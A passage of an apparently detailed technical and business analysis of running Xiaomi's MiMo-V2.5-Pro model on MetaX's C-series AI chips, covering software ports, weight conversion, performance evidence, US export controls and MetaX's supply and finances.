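Baidu's engineers could build on an existing window-attention kernel, the model's code in vLLM's development version, and a plugin that already supported more than 20 families of models. According to Baidu Intelligent Cloud Tech Hub's *How vLLM‑Kunlun Brings CUDA‑Like Inference to Kunlun XPU*, the plugin identifies itself to vLLM as a CUDA device so that vLLM's CUDA-specific code works without changes.

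MetaX was probably in a similar position in April 2026. If it had the weights when Xiaomi's beta opened, the five days before release could well have been enough for a basic port. The larger model would have needed more testing because it probably had to run across two servers.

### Expert routing

Some fast routing kernels support only certain numbers of experts. MetaX's kernels seem likely to support the 384 in each expert layer of MiMo-V2.5-Pro, because an example in MetaX's documentation picks eight experts out of 448. If they did not, vLLM would need a slower method that uses general PyTorch operations.

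A kernel has to match the model's rule for scoring experts as well as the number of experts. The kernel in that example, written for DeepSeek-style models, also takes a list of corrections, one for each expert. Applying the wrong rule would send tokens to the wrong experts and could produce nonsense without any error message.

Another kernel then groups the tokens by expert and performs the multiplications. The experts contain about 98% of the model's parameters, so the speed of this kernel matters a great deal. MetaX's engineers were still optimizing this step in June 2026, more than a month after the MiMo announcement. They were working on an option in vLLM-MetaX to send the multiplications to mctlass, one of MetaX's own libraries, when the weights are in BF16.

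### Converting the FP8 weights

Xiaomi divided each FP8 matrix into squares of 128 by 128 weights, with one scaling factor for each square. A chip that supports FP8 also needs a multiplication kernel that applies the right factor to each square, or the results are useless. On the C500 and probably the C550, the software has to convert the weights instead.

Converting to BF16 is safer, though it uses more memory. BF16 keeps more digits than FP8, so the only new error comes from rounding each weight after multiplying it by the scaling factor. This rounding changes a weight by at most about 0.4%, whereas the original rounding to FP8 can change it by about 6%.

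INT8 saves memory but is riskier, because its values are evenly spaced, while FP8's are much closer together near zero. If a square contained FP8's largest value, 448, and the converter used one scaling factor for the whole square, INT8's 127 positive values would be about 3.5 apart. Positive values up to 1.75 would then round to zero, including about half of the positive values FP8 can express. Small weights usually have little influence on the result, and better conversion methods reduce the damage, but engineers still have to test the converted model.

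Both options appear in a set of patches for Huawei's Ascend chips on GitCode, a Chinese code-hosting site. The patches support MiMo-V2.5, the smaller model Xiaomi released alongside the Pro version. They can load the FP8 weights and convert them at startup, but this is slow, so the instructions recommend converting them to BF16 in advance. The conversion program also has a setting for MiMo-V2.5-Pro.

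Operators can use INT8 weights instead, which let the smaller model run on eight Ascend devices with its full million-token context. The latest patches fix a quality problem in INT8 results when the model processes images. The instructions contain no further details, but the problem shows why a converted model needs testing.

The Ascend instructions also show a problem with how Xiaomi stored the attention weights. Xiaomi packed the query, key and value weights together in parts, four for MiMo-V2.5 and eight for the Pro version, and the software needs the number of parts to separate the weights correctly. The patches assume eight by default, so an operator who forgets to change this for the smaller model gets garbled text. To split the Pro version's attention layers across 16 MetaX cards, the software would first have to unpack the eight parts correctly.

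Such conversions are common on other chips. In SGLang's guide for Ascend, MiMo-V2-Flash runs from 8-bit weights on eight devices that each have 64 GB of memory, as much as a C500. SGL-JAX, a version of SGLang for Google's TPU chips, also converts the FP8 weights of MiMo-V2.5-Pro.

On Baidu's P800, INT8 was up to 5.45 times as fast as BF16 for MiMo-V2-Flash, according to BestHub's *How vLLM‑Kunlun Unlocks Peak LLM Performance on Kunlun XPU*. INT8 halves the data and typically doubles a chip's peak arithmetic rate, which would explain a speedup of about two times. The rest probably comes from better INT8 kernels. An operator with C500s would have good reason to choose INT8, which also halves the number of cards needed, if the model's answers remained accurate.

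### Multi-token prediction

MiMo-V2.5-Pro has three small extra layers that propose several tokens at a time, a technique known as multi-token prediction. To check the proposals, the attention kernel has to process several new tokens per request at once instead of one. If MetaX's kernel could not do this, an operator could switch the feature off, and the model would give answers of the same quality, but more slowly.

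Baidu's new attention kernel could process up to 32 tokens at once, far more than MiMo-V2-Flash needed. But Baidu could not use this feature at first because vLLM's support for it still had problems.

According to the Ascend instructions on GitCode, two proposals per step gave the best speed, 88.3 tokens per second. That was 77% faster than without the feature, but much less than the threefold increase Xiaomi advertises for the Pro version.

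Incomplete support for the extra layers can waste much of their benefit. In Xiaomi's service, these layers at first did not process the user's prompt, so they lacked valid cache data for the first 128 tokens of each answer, and the main model rejected most of their proposals. Xiaomi reports that fixing this made generation 2.3 times as fast for the first 128 tokens and 1.5 times as fast for the next 128. The problem mattered because coding agents mostly write short outputs, many of which ended before the extra layers had enough data.

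### Which build MetaX probably used

MetaX names each release of its plugin after the version of vLLM it works with. vLLM-MetaX's *Quickstart* guide lists the matching versions of MXMACA and mcoplib for each release, and warns that other combinations may cause errors.

| Version | vLLM-MetaX release | MXMACA | mcoplib | MiMo-V2.5 in stable vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17.0 | March 2026 | 3.5.3 | 0.4.2 | No |
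| 0.18.0 | April 2026 | 3.5.3 | 0.4.3 | No |
| 0.19.0 | May 2026 | 3.5.3 | 0.4.4 | No |
| 0.20.0 | June 2026 | 3.7.0 | 0.4.5 | No |
| 0.21.0 | After 10 June 2026 | 3.7.1 | 0.4.6 | Yes |

No stable release of vLLM supported MiMo-V2.5-Pro when Xiaomi published the weights. The release notes for version 0.20.0 mention only code for interpreting MiMo models' output. MiMo-V2.5 first appears as a new type of model in the notes for version 0.21.0. MetaX released its plugin for that version at least six weeks after announcing support for the model.

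The version of the plugin that MetaX released in April therefore almost certainly could not run the model without additions. This is an inference from the release dates, since MetaX has not named the software it used. There are three likely possibilities:

- MetaX combined a development version of its plugin with a development version of vLLM. The plugin's main branch follows vLLM's unreleased code, although MetaX does not guarantee that it works.
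- MetaX added the model's code to an older version, such as 0.18.0. It could have started from the code for MiMo-V2-Flash, which vLLM's *MiMo V2 Flash* guide runs on ordinary installations.
- MetaX used SGLang. Xiaomi's description of the model recommends SGLang for the best performance, and mcoplib includes kernels for it. SGLang had also supported MiMo-V2-Flash since that model's release day, according to LMSYS's *SGLang Day-0 Support for MiMo-V2-Flash Model* (2025), an article from the organization behind SGLang.

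A special build would not have been unusual. AMD provided one for its release-day port, and even owners of Nvidia hardware needed development versions. In the Nvidia developer forum discussion *MiMo-V2.5 (New model)*, a user reported running the smaller MiMo-V2.5 on four small Nvidia computers with a development version of SGLang, and posted the working configuration to spare others several days of debugging.

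But a special build does affect what customers could do on 28 April. A C-series owner who installed MetaX's public plugin that day would have needed more code, from MetaX or someone else, to run MiMo-V2.5-Pro.

MetaX can reuse much of the work for Xiaomi's next generation of models. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes the same combination of full attention and 128-token windows, along with sparse experts and multi-token prediction. The new models also add components for processing images and sound, which need their own kernels.

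## What has been disclosed and measured about performance

Nobody appears to have published a speed or accuracy measurement for MiMo-V2.5-Pro on MetaX's chips. In tests with smaller models, the C550 was somewhat behind Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. The closest evidence for a very large model comes from a service in which MetaX's C600s process users' prompts and Nvidia GPUs generate the answers.

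### Four meanings of "it runs"

When a company says a model runs on its chips, it may mean any of four things. One is that the model loads, and evidence of that is only weak evidence for the other three.

| Claim | Public evidence for MiMo-V2.5-Pro on MetaX's chips | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The model loads and answers | MetaX's announcement and Xiaomi's release note | Software and a launch command that outsiders can try |
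| Its answers match the original's | None | The same tests on MetaX's and Nvidia's chips |
| It is fast enough to be worth using | "Run smoothly" and "better performance", without figures | Speeds for stated hardware, text lengths and numbers of users |
| Customers use it | None | A named customer, or a public service on MetaX's chips |

Accuracy needs a separate test because a faulty port can still produce fluent text. AMD supplied a command for one such test, GSM8K, with five worked examples before each problem. The benchmark has 1,319 problems, so a one-point drop means only about 13 more wrong answers, which harmless rounding differences could also cause. The prompts are also short, so the test would miss a fault that appears only after 100,000 tokens.

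Engineers can run a stricter test by giving the same text to two systems and comparing the probabilities they compute for each next token. The eight-H200 setup in vLLM's guide is the natural reference. The test should also use all the MetaX cards together. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of inconsistencies between AI chips, tested only single devices and noted that communication between cards may cause further inconsistencies.

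Users care about how long they wait for the first token, which depends mostly on how fast the chips process the prompt, and how long each later token takes. Both depend heavily on the settings. In *Demystifying the Design Space and Best Practices for Heterogeneous LLM Inference*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) raised the rate that a 32-billion-parameter model could sustain on a single server with Nvidia GPUs from 0.1 to 1.0 requests per second just by storing the KV cache in FP8 instead of BF16.

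There is no public sign of customers either. Neither MetaX nor FlagOS appears to have released a container image (a package with the serving program and everything it needs) for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, although vLLM-MetaX officially supports deployment only through images from MetaX's developer community. MetaX may have given customers an image privately. No cloud service appears to offer the model on MetaX's chips.

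### What AMD, Amazon and MetaX disclosed on release day

| | AMD | Amazon | MetaX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | MI355X | Trainium2 | "C series" |
| Number of chips | 8 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Ways to run the model | Two container images with launch commands | Three routes through its cloud | None |
| Accuracy | Test command, no score | Nothing | Nothing |
| Speed | No figures | No figures | No figures |

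According to BestHub's condensed repost of *How AWS Achieved Day‑0 Adaptation of Xiaomi's MiMo‑V2.5‑Pro* by Amazon Cloud Developers, Amazon customers could run the model by renting a Trainium server with the software already installed, using Amazon's managed hosting service, or building their own cluster from a container image. The article claims high throughput and low latency but does not state how many chips a customer would need.

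AMD's SGLang launch command includes two restrictions that AMD's prose doesn't mention. It turns off the reuse of stored keys and values between requests that begin with the same text. A coding agent resends its growing history with every step, so without this reuse the chips have to process the whole history again each time. The command also caps the number of simultaneous requests at 64. MetaX's port could have similar restrictions that nobody outside the company knows about.

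The same command selects attention kernels written in Triton. MetaX's only technical claim was that its software compiles Triton for its chips, so its engineers may have started from those kernels.

AMD, Amazon and MetaX have not published speed figures for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, so readers can't tell from their announcements whose chips run the model best. AMD's customers could reproduce its setup on release day, and Amazon's could at least rent the right hardware, but MetaX's had to rely on the company's claim.

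### MetaX's list of tested models

vLLM-MetaX's *Supported Models* lists models that MetaX's engineers have tested with their vLLM plugin. On 21 July 2026, twelve weeks after the announcement, it included no MiMo model.

The absence of MiMo-V2.5-Pro from the list proves little, because the list lags behind the software. It also omits DeepSeek V4, which the plugin's code supported by 15 May, and Gemma 4, which vLLM-MetaX described as fully supported in its May release. MetaX could also have run MiMo-V2.5-Pro under SGLang, which the list does not cover.

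The largest models on the list are DeepSeek-V3 and closely related models, with 671 billion parameters. The list marks them as supporting pipeline parallelism, which places different layers on different cards and can spread a model over two servers. This makes it more plausible that a trillion-parameter model would load, but the list gives no speeds, accuracy scores or card counts for any model.

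### Training speed on the C550

The most detailed and most independent measurements of a C-series chip come from Pan and colleagues, who trained their SpikingBrain models on C550s. Two of the researchers, however, work at MetaX.

Engineers often judge a training run by its model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that the run puts to use:

MFU = (operations per token × tokens per second per chip) / peak operations per second per chip

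Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how the weights should change. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that is about 42 billion operations per token.

Pan and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model at 1,558 tokens per second per C550, with an MFU of 23.4%. With the work divided among the GPUs in the same way, they measured an MFU of 25.8% on Nvidia's A800, a version of the A100 with slower links between chips.

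These percentages are shares of different peaks. At 1,558 tokens per second, a C550 performs about 65 trillion useful operations per second. If that is 23.4% of its peak, the peak is about 280 TFLOPS, a figure MetaX has not published. *Puro-2B* (2026) lists the A100's peak as 312 TFLOPS, and the A800 has the same processor. At an MFU of 25.8%, the A800 therefore performs about 80 trillion useful operations per second, which is equivalent to about 1,900 tokens per second. By this estimate, the C550 trained the model about 19% more slowly than the A800, although its MFU was only 9% lower.

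The difference is much larger with newer chips. Nvidia's H100 has a BF16 peak of about 990 TFLOPS, half its FP8 rate. If it also reached the C550's MFU of 23.4%, it would train the same model about 3.5 times as fast as the C550.

The 280 TFLOPS estimate is rough, because the six-operations rule leaves out part of the attention computation and "7 billion" is rounded. MFU also depends on the software and the model. *Puro-2B* reports about 73% on Nvidia gaming cards, by its own counting method. Both SpikingBrain figures are low by comparison, so better-tuned software might change the ranking.

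The C550 was at a disadvantage because the team had to use older versions of PyTorch and Triton, as newer ones did not work with MetaX's software. They also kept block sizes small in their Triton kernels to avoid crashes, which slowed the kernels. When they split long texts across several servers, some runs ran out of memory or deadlocked. They fixed this by forcing the GPUs to synchronize after each exchange.

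After these fixes, training ran for more than two weeks without interruption, which is good evidence of stability at a modest scale. The settings for the MFU measurement imply 32 GPUs, and those for training the same model on long texts imply 256.

The team also converted an existing model, Qwen2.5-7B, rather than training one from scratch. The conversion used about 150 billion tokens, while Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2.5-Pro on 27 trillion. Training a model with 42 billion active parameters on that many tokens takes about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations. At the rate measured on the C550, 500 cards would need more than six years and 10,000 cards about four months. A real run would probably take longer, since a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model requires far more communication between cards. The SpikingBrain results show that MetaX's chips can train language models, but they are weak evidence that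 the chips could train one like MiMo-V2.5-Pro.

### Inference speed on the C550

Pan and colleagues also compared the C550 with the A100 on running text through a model without changing its weights, which is the same kind of work as processing a user's prompt.

| Tokens in the text | A100, tokens per second | C550, tokens per second | C550 relative to A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 11,141 | 8,266 | 74% |
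| 2,048 | 12,317 | 10,440 | 85% |
| 4,096 | 12,524 | 10,898 | 87% |
| 8,192 | 12,622 | 11,392 | 90% |
| 16,384 | 12,769 | 11,847 | 93% |

The paper gives the first ratio as 77%, but the speeds it reports work out to 74%. The C550 probably catches up on longer texts because each kernel then does more work, so the fixed delay in starting it matters less.

At two operations per parameter, the best C550 result corresponds to about 166 trillion operations per second, well above the peak of 128 TFLOPS that EvoKernel lists for the C500. Either the C550 is a much faster chip or EvoKernel's figure is too low. At the measured rate, 16 C550s would take about 0.3 seconds to do the arithmetic for a 10,000-token MiMo prompt, not counting communication.

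The team then timed separate parts of the model, processing 65,536 tokens at once. Overall, the two chips were within 2% of each other. The C550 was about 6% faster on the feed-forward layers, which consist mostly of large matrix multiplications. On sliding-window attention, it ranged from 6% faster to 4% slower. It was much slower only on linear attention, a substitute for ordinary attention that needs less computation, where it took 24% to 55% longer.

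This result is fairly encouraging for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which uses sliding-window attention but not linear attention. However, MiMo's feed-forward layers are divided into 384 experts, and each expert receives only a small share of the tokens, so the multiplications are smaller and harder to run efficiently than those in this test.

A further test by the same team gives more reason for caution. They ran two mixture-of-experts models on several C550s under vLLM, with and without expert parallelism, which puts whole experts on different cards. Without it, vLLM normally splits every expert across all the cards. The times cover reading the text and writing 128 tokens:

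| Model | Tokens in the text | With expert parallelism | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32,000 | 10.5 s | 3.2 s |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 128,000 | 35.0 s | 8.0 s |
| SpikingBrain-76B | 32,000 | 9.5 s | 5.3 s |
| SpikingBrain-76B | 128,000 | 27.1 s | 14.1 s |

In a test on MetaX's chips, expert parallelism made Mixtral more than four times slower on the longest texts. Xiaomi's SGLang example for MiMo-V2.5-Pro relies on the same technique. If MiMo-V2.5-Pro slowed down similarly, a port to MetaX's chips would lose much of its speed or need a different way of dividing the model. But the team did not repeat the test on Nvidia GPUs, so the cause could be vLLM rather than MetaX's chips. MetaX has also updated its software many times since the test.

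These tests also did not measure writing speed separately.

### Tests of single kernels

Results for single kernels are a poor guide to how fast a whole model runs. In the *Kernel-Smith* test of 45 operations on MetaX's chips, DeepSeek-V3.2's code was on average eight times as fast as the code it started from. But that starting code was CUDA written by another language model, so it probably left a lot of room for improvement. *Kernel-Smith* does not compare MetaX's chips with Nvidia's.

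Speeding up one kernel speeds up the complete model by less, because each kernel does only part of the work. The same team made an expert-routing kernel 36% faster on Nvidia's H200, but DeepSeek-V3.2's total output rose by only 1.9% to 3.0%.

Other tests are relevant to the claim that MetaX's software supports Triton. In *KernelGenBench*, Zang, Tao and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write Triton kernels for 110 PyTorch operations on six hardware platforms. One agent produced correct kernels for 87% of the operations on Nvidia's chips but only 25% on those of Iluvatar CoreX, another company on Xiaomi's release-day list. The agent, rather than the compiler, may have caused some of these failures. Still, the results suggest that a chip can support Triton without running Triton code as reliably as Nvidia's chips do. Zang and colleagues named four of the six platforms, none of them MetaX's, and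 kept the other two anonymous.

### A very large model on the C600

The strongest evidence about very large models comes from a commercial service for GLM-5.1, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model. Wang and colleagues, several of whom work at MetaX, described the service in June 2026. For each request, MetaX's C600 chips process the prompt and fill the KV cache. The system then sends the cache to GPUs from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and those GPUs generate the answer.

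| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompt length | 64,000 tokens |
| Answer length | 512 tokens |
| Requests arriving | 1.8 per second |
| Requests completed | 1.62 per second |
| Prompt tokens | 107,700 per second |
| Median wait for the first token | At most 5 seconds |
| Time per further token, for 90% of requests | At most 30 milliseconds |
| Length of the steady run | 5 hours |

The reported prompt-token rate almost certainly includes cached tokens, because it is close to the rate of completed requests times the full prompt length. On average, the system found 90% of each prompt already in its cache from earlier requests. Excluding those tokens leaves about 11,000 newly processed tokens per second for the whole group of C600s. Wang and colleagues do not explain why the service completed fewer requests than arrived.

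The accuracy results are the closest thing to a test of whether a very large model stays accurate on MetaX's chips. An error in the C600s' computation would have affected the answers through the KV cache. On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition for high-school students, the service scored 93, compared with the official score of 95.3. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, it scored 73.4, compared with 76.4.

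Wang and colleagues conclude that dividing the work caused no measurable loss of quality, but the tests could easily have missed a small one. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap there amounts to less than one. The three-point gap on SWE-bench Verified is 15 of 500 tasks, which could be chance or a slight loss of quality.

The C600s ran the model in INT8, although MetaX says the chip supports FP8. Wang and colleagues advise operators to treat a number format as usable only when the software has working kernels for it. MetaX's FP8 kernels may not have been ready, or INT8 may have been faster. If the kernels were not ready, anyone running MiMo-V2.5-Pro on C600s would have had to convert Xiaomi's FP8 weights, which risks reducing accuracy.

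The choice of Nvidia GPUs for writing also suggests that the C600 may have less memory bandwidth than the Hopper GPUs, though MetaX has not disclosed the figure. Wang and colleagues describe the usual arrangement as processing prompts on chips that are cheap or easy to obtain, and writing on chips with high memory bandwidth. The service shows that customers' requests for a very large model can run partly on MetaX's chips, but it provides no evidence about how fast those chips write.

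Nobody appears to have published a field test of a very large model running entirely on MetaX's chips, though there has been one for Huawei's Ascend chips. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) covers mixture-of-experts models on Ascend and describes Huawei's vLLM plugin as having only some of the features available on Nvidia's chips, with the selection varying by version. A similar study of MetaX's plugin would show which of MiMo-V2.5-Pro's features work on the C series and how much slower the model runs without the missing ones.

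## How US export controls affect Chinese developers and MetaX

US export controls both help and hurt MetaX. They limit which Nvidia chips Chinese companies can buy or rent, which brings customers to MetaX. They also limit who may manufacture MetaX's designs and who may sell it high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so MetaX may struggle to make enough chips for those customers. In its half-year report, MetaX names the controls as one cause of a "golden" period for Chinese AI chip companies and lists them among the risks to its own supply.

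MetaX's revenue and the Chinese market for AI chips both more than doubled in 2025, and MetaX's share of that market stayed at about half a percent.

### What Chinese companies can buy

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the controls. It rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

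For Nvidia's H100 and H200, the FP8 peak gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800.

The first rules, in October 2022, covered chips with both a TPP of at least 4,800 and very fast links to other chips. Nvidia could keep selling to China by slowing down the links, as it did with the A800. In October 2023, BIS replaced the link-speed test with a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip now needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) also describes a "gray zone" of somewhat weaker chips, which sellers had to report to BIS before exporting them.

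Chinese companies cannot avoid these rules by buying through a foreign subsidiary. Since November 2023, a company headquartered in China has needed a licence wherever it takes delivery. The withdrawal of a later rule cast some doubt on this, but BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the requirement still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

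Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, to stay within the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for that chip too, which stopped sales. In July the government told Nvidia that it would grant the licences.

The H200 is much more powerful, and until January 2026 BIS would normally have refused to license it for China. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) explains that BIS has considered such applications case by case since 15 January. Sellers have to meet several conditions:

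- The total TPP of the exported chips may not exceed half that of the chips shipped to customers in the US, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.
- An independent laboratory has to check every shipment before it leaves the US. The rule from BIS also requires a list of any remote users in China and seven other places.
- The chips may not go to military users, and the buyer needs procedures to keep such users from gaining remote access.
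- The sale is subject to a 25% tariff, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), a data centre company's blog post.

When Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.5-Pro in April 2026, a Chinese company could legally buy the eight H200s in vLLM's guide only if the seller had a licence.

In practice, the buyer also needed the Chinese government's consent. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese customs was blocking the H200. Two weeks later, it reported that the government had approved a first batch. China imposed these limits mostly through instructions to companies instead of published rules, so it is hard to establish exactly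 what they covered in April 2026 or what they cover today.

### What they can rent abroad

A Chinese company can also rent remote access to Nvidia chips in a data centre outside China. The legality of such rentals was unclear in April 2026. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was not subject to the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this advice but describes the position for advanced AI chips as "less settled".

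BIS had also warned in May 2025 that supplying chips to a data centre that trains models for Chinese companies was a sign of possible military or weapons use, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports. Because this warning was specifically about training, a data centre took less legal risk by renting chips to a Chinese company for inference than for training.

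Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know the data centre will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that this limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. It can also apply to chips installed years ago if the operator starts using them for Chinese customers.

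Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. At eight H200s per copy, that many chips could run more than 90 copies of MiMo-V2.5-Pro for inference.

The limit is much more restrictive for training. Xiaomi's training run took about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations, by the estimate in the previous section. At 40% of their BF16 peak, 750 H200s would need almost nine months for one such run, not counting the experiments that precede it. A company could rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unlinked data centres, but this would mainly help with inference, because the chips in a training run have to be linked.

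The rule also closes some indirect routes. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if the data centre's customer uses remote access to train models for Chinese companies. So a Chinese developer can't simply have a foreign partner rent the chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

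The effect on existing rentals will depend on how BIS treats licence applications. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will decide case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so it may approve some applications. The rule exempts the recommender systems that online shops and social networks use.

A court might also find that BIS lacks the authority to regulate rentals. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it this authority, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. The House passed that bill by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl, but BIS issued the rule without waiting for the bill to become law.

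| What a Chinese company wants to do | 28 April 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy H200s for use in China | US licence, case by case, plus Chinese consent in practice | Apparently the same |
| Buy H200s through a foreign subsidiary | US licence | US licence |
| Rent a few hundred H200s abroad for inference | No clear licence requirement | No licence if the data centre stays below 12 million TPP |
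| Rent several thousand H200s abroad for training | Unsettled, with a warning from BIS | US licence |

MetaX could gain customers from the new rule, but mostly for training, where its chips are least proven. Companies that only want to run a model like MiMo-V2.5-Pro can still rent a useful number of Nvidia chips abroad, if they are willing to send their users' data there.

### How Chinese policy favours domestic chips

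China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) calls for an "independent, controllable" system of hardware and software. It also calls for joint work on models, chips, cloud services and applications, according to Global Times. Day-zero adaptations such as MetaX's closely fit this description, so both chipmakers and model developers have a political reason to announce them. The quoted passages contain no targets or purchasing requirements.

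Procurement rules have a more direct effect. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the Chinese government had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed. Such an instruction could affect several kinds of MetaX customers, including public AI computing platforms and telecom operators.

In May 2026, MetaX's C600 passed a security and reliability evaluation by two state testing centres. Chinese government bodies already use the lists of products that pass this evaluation when choosing processors and operating systems. Passing gives MetaX access to these buyers but does not oblige them to choose its chips.

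The state also supports chip companies financially. In May 2024, China announced the third round of its national chip investment fund, worth $48 billion, which brought the total since 2014 to more than $100 billion. The Reuters report *Exclusive-Chinese AI chip firms downgrading designs to secure TSMC production, sources say* (Potkin, 2024) adds that chip companies receive tax breaks, cheap loans and money from local governments. Also in May 2024, MetaX won government funding to develop a training chip that could be made in China.

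Direct grants seem to be a small part of MetaX's income. In the first half of 2026, it recorded 9.3 million yuan in grants outside its ordinary business, equal to 0.7% of its revenue. This figure excludes regular grants tied to its ordinary business, so the total may be higher. The state is also an investor through a national fund for restructuring state-owned companies, which held 1.76% of MetaX's shares at the end of 2025.

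### The C280 and MetaX's access to foundries

MetaX designs chips but has no factories. A foundry makes its processors, and other companies package them with HBM and mount them on cards. TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, is Taiwanese but uses American equipment, so US rules also restrict what it may make for Chinese customers.

These restrictions affected MetaX soon after BIS tightened them in October 2023. Two people told Potkin that MetaX and Enflame submitted less powerful designs to TSMC late that year to comply with the rules. MetaX's design was the C280, and the same sources said the company had run out of its best chip, the C500, in China in early 2024.

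MetaX submitted the weaker design before it ran out of C500s, so the shortage probably did not prompt the design. Both probably happened because TSMC could no longer make the C500 for MetaX under the new rules. The shortage came within about four months of the C500 entering volume production in February 2024. MetaX did not respond to Potkin's questions and TSMC would not discuss individual customers, so the account relies on anonymous sources.

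Because of the performance density test, a small change to a chip might not have been enough to avoid the licence requirement. At the C550's estimated BF16 peak of about 280 trillion operations per second, its TPP would be 280 × 16, or about 4,480, just under the limit of 4,800. But a chip with that TPP would still need a licence if its area were less than about 760 square millimetres, because its density would exceed 5.92. Foundries' equipment cannot make single chips much larger than 850 square millimetres, so a designer would have to make the chip almost as large as possible or reduce its speed considerably.

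It is unclear whether MetaX sold many C280s. Its 2025 annual report (沐曦股份, 2026) lists only the C500 and C600 series under chips for both training and inference, though MetaX may count the C280 as part of the C500 series.

Chinese foundries were not an easy alternative. Two of Potkin's sources said that only one, SMIC, could make advanced GPUs in large numbers, and that until shortly before the article it had reserved all that capacity for Huawei. In 2024, SMIC agreed to give a small share of the capacity to Chinese AI chip companies that US sanctions had cut off from foreign foundries. MetaX was probably not one of those companies, because it could still submit designs to TSMC.

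The rules have become stricter since then. In December 2024, the US restricted exports of HBM itself to China. In January 2025, it told foundries to presume that an advanced processor ordered by a Chinese designer needs a licence unless evidence shows otherwise. The November 2026 rule further tightens the controls on foundries and packaging companies.

MetaX's customers may also face some legal risk. In May 2025, BIS warned that using advanced chips designed or made in China "risks violating" US export rules, because the chips may have been made without a required licence. BIS gave Huawei's Ascend chips as an example but did not limit the warning to them. A company that operates only in China can probably ignore the warning. But MetaX wants to expand abroad, and a foreign customer with American suppliers would have reason to ask where its chips come from.

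### Who makes the C600

MetaX started work on the C600 in February 2024, according to TrendForce, months after the new rules. The half-year report describes the C600 as the company's first chip made with an "all-domestic process" and calls this its most important feature. MetaX expects the C600 to become its main product.

MetaX does not name the foundry. SMIC is the obvious candidate, given what Potkin's sources said, but other Chinese foundries may have caught up since 2024.

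It is also unclear whether the C600 is entirely Chinese. In the same report, MetaX more cautiously claims "certain breakthroughs" in finding domestic sources for chip manufacturing, packaging, memory, design software and ready-made circuit designs. It still bought some of these from abroad in 2025, and its HBM came at least partly from foreign makers. "All-domestic process" may refer only to how the processor is made, not to the HBM3e memory next to it. If so, US restrictions on HBM could still limit how many C600s MetaX can build.

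MetaX's accounts suggest that supply is a serious concern. At the end of June 2026, it had paid suppliers 2.2 billion yuan in advance, about 1.7 times its revenue for the half-year and up from 0.83 billion six months earlier. It also held 1.4 billion yuan of inventory. MetaX says it is ordering early and building up reserves because of the international situation, and warns that it could lose money if suppliers deliver late or not at all.

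These advance payments were a major reason MetaX's operations used 1.3 billion yuan of cash in six months. The payments could reflect a shortage, or MetaX could have been ordering more parts because it expected to sell many more chips. Both are probably true, since its revenue rose sharply in the following quarter.

MetaX's next generation of GPUs may be harder to make. MetaX says the C600 project uses a domestic supply chain, but says only that the next project will use "advanced" manufacturing. Its budget of 2.04 billion yuan matches that of the project TrendForce identifies as the C700. TrendForce had reported that pilot testing would begin in the second quarter of 2026, but at the end of June MetaX still listed the project as in development.

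### Sales and profits

MetaX had almost no sales until 2023. Its revenue in 2022 was 426,400 yuan, according to its announcement for the Shanghai listing. The table shows how quickly it has grown since. The last column leaves out gains and losses that MetaX considers outside its ordinary business, such as changes in the value of its investments.

| Period | Revenue (million yuan) | Net profit (million yuan) | Net profit from ordinary business (million yuan) |
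|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 53 | −871 | −890 |
| 2024 | 743 | −1,409 | −1,044 |
| 2025 | 1,644 | −789 | −830 |
| January to June 2026 | 1,324 | 612 | −49 |
| July to September 2026 | 1,500 | 27 | 308 |

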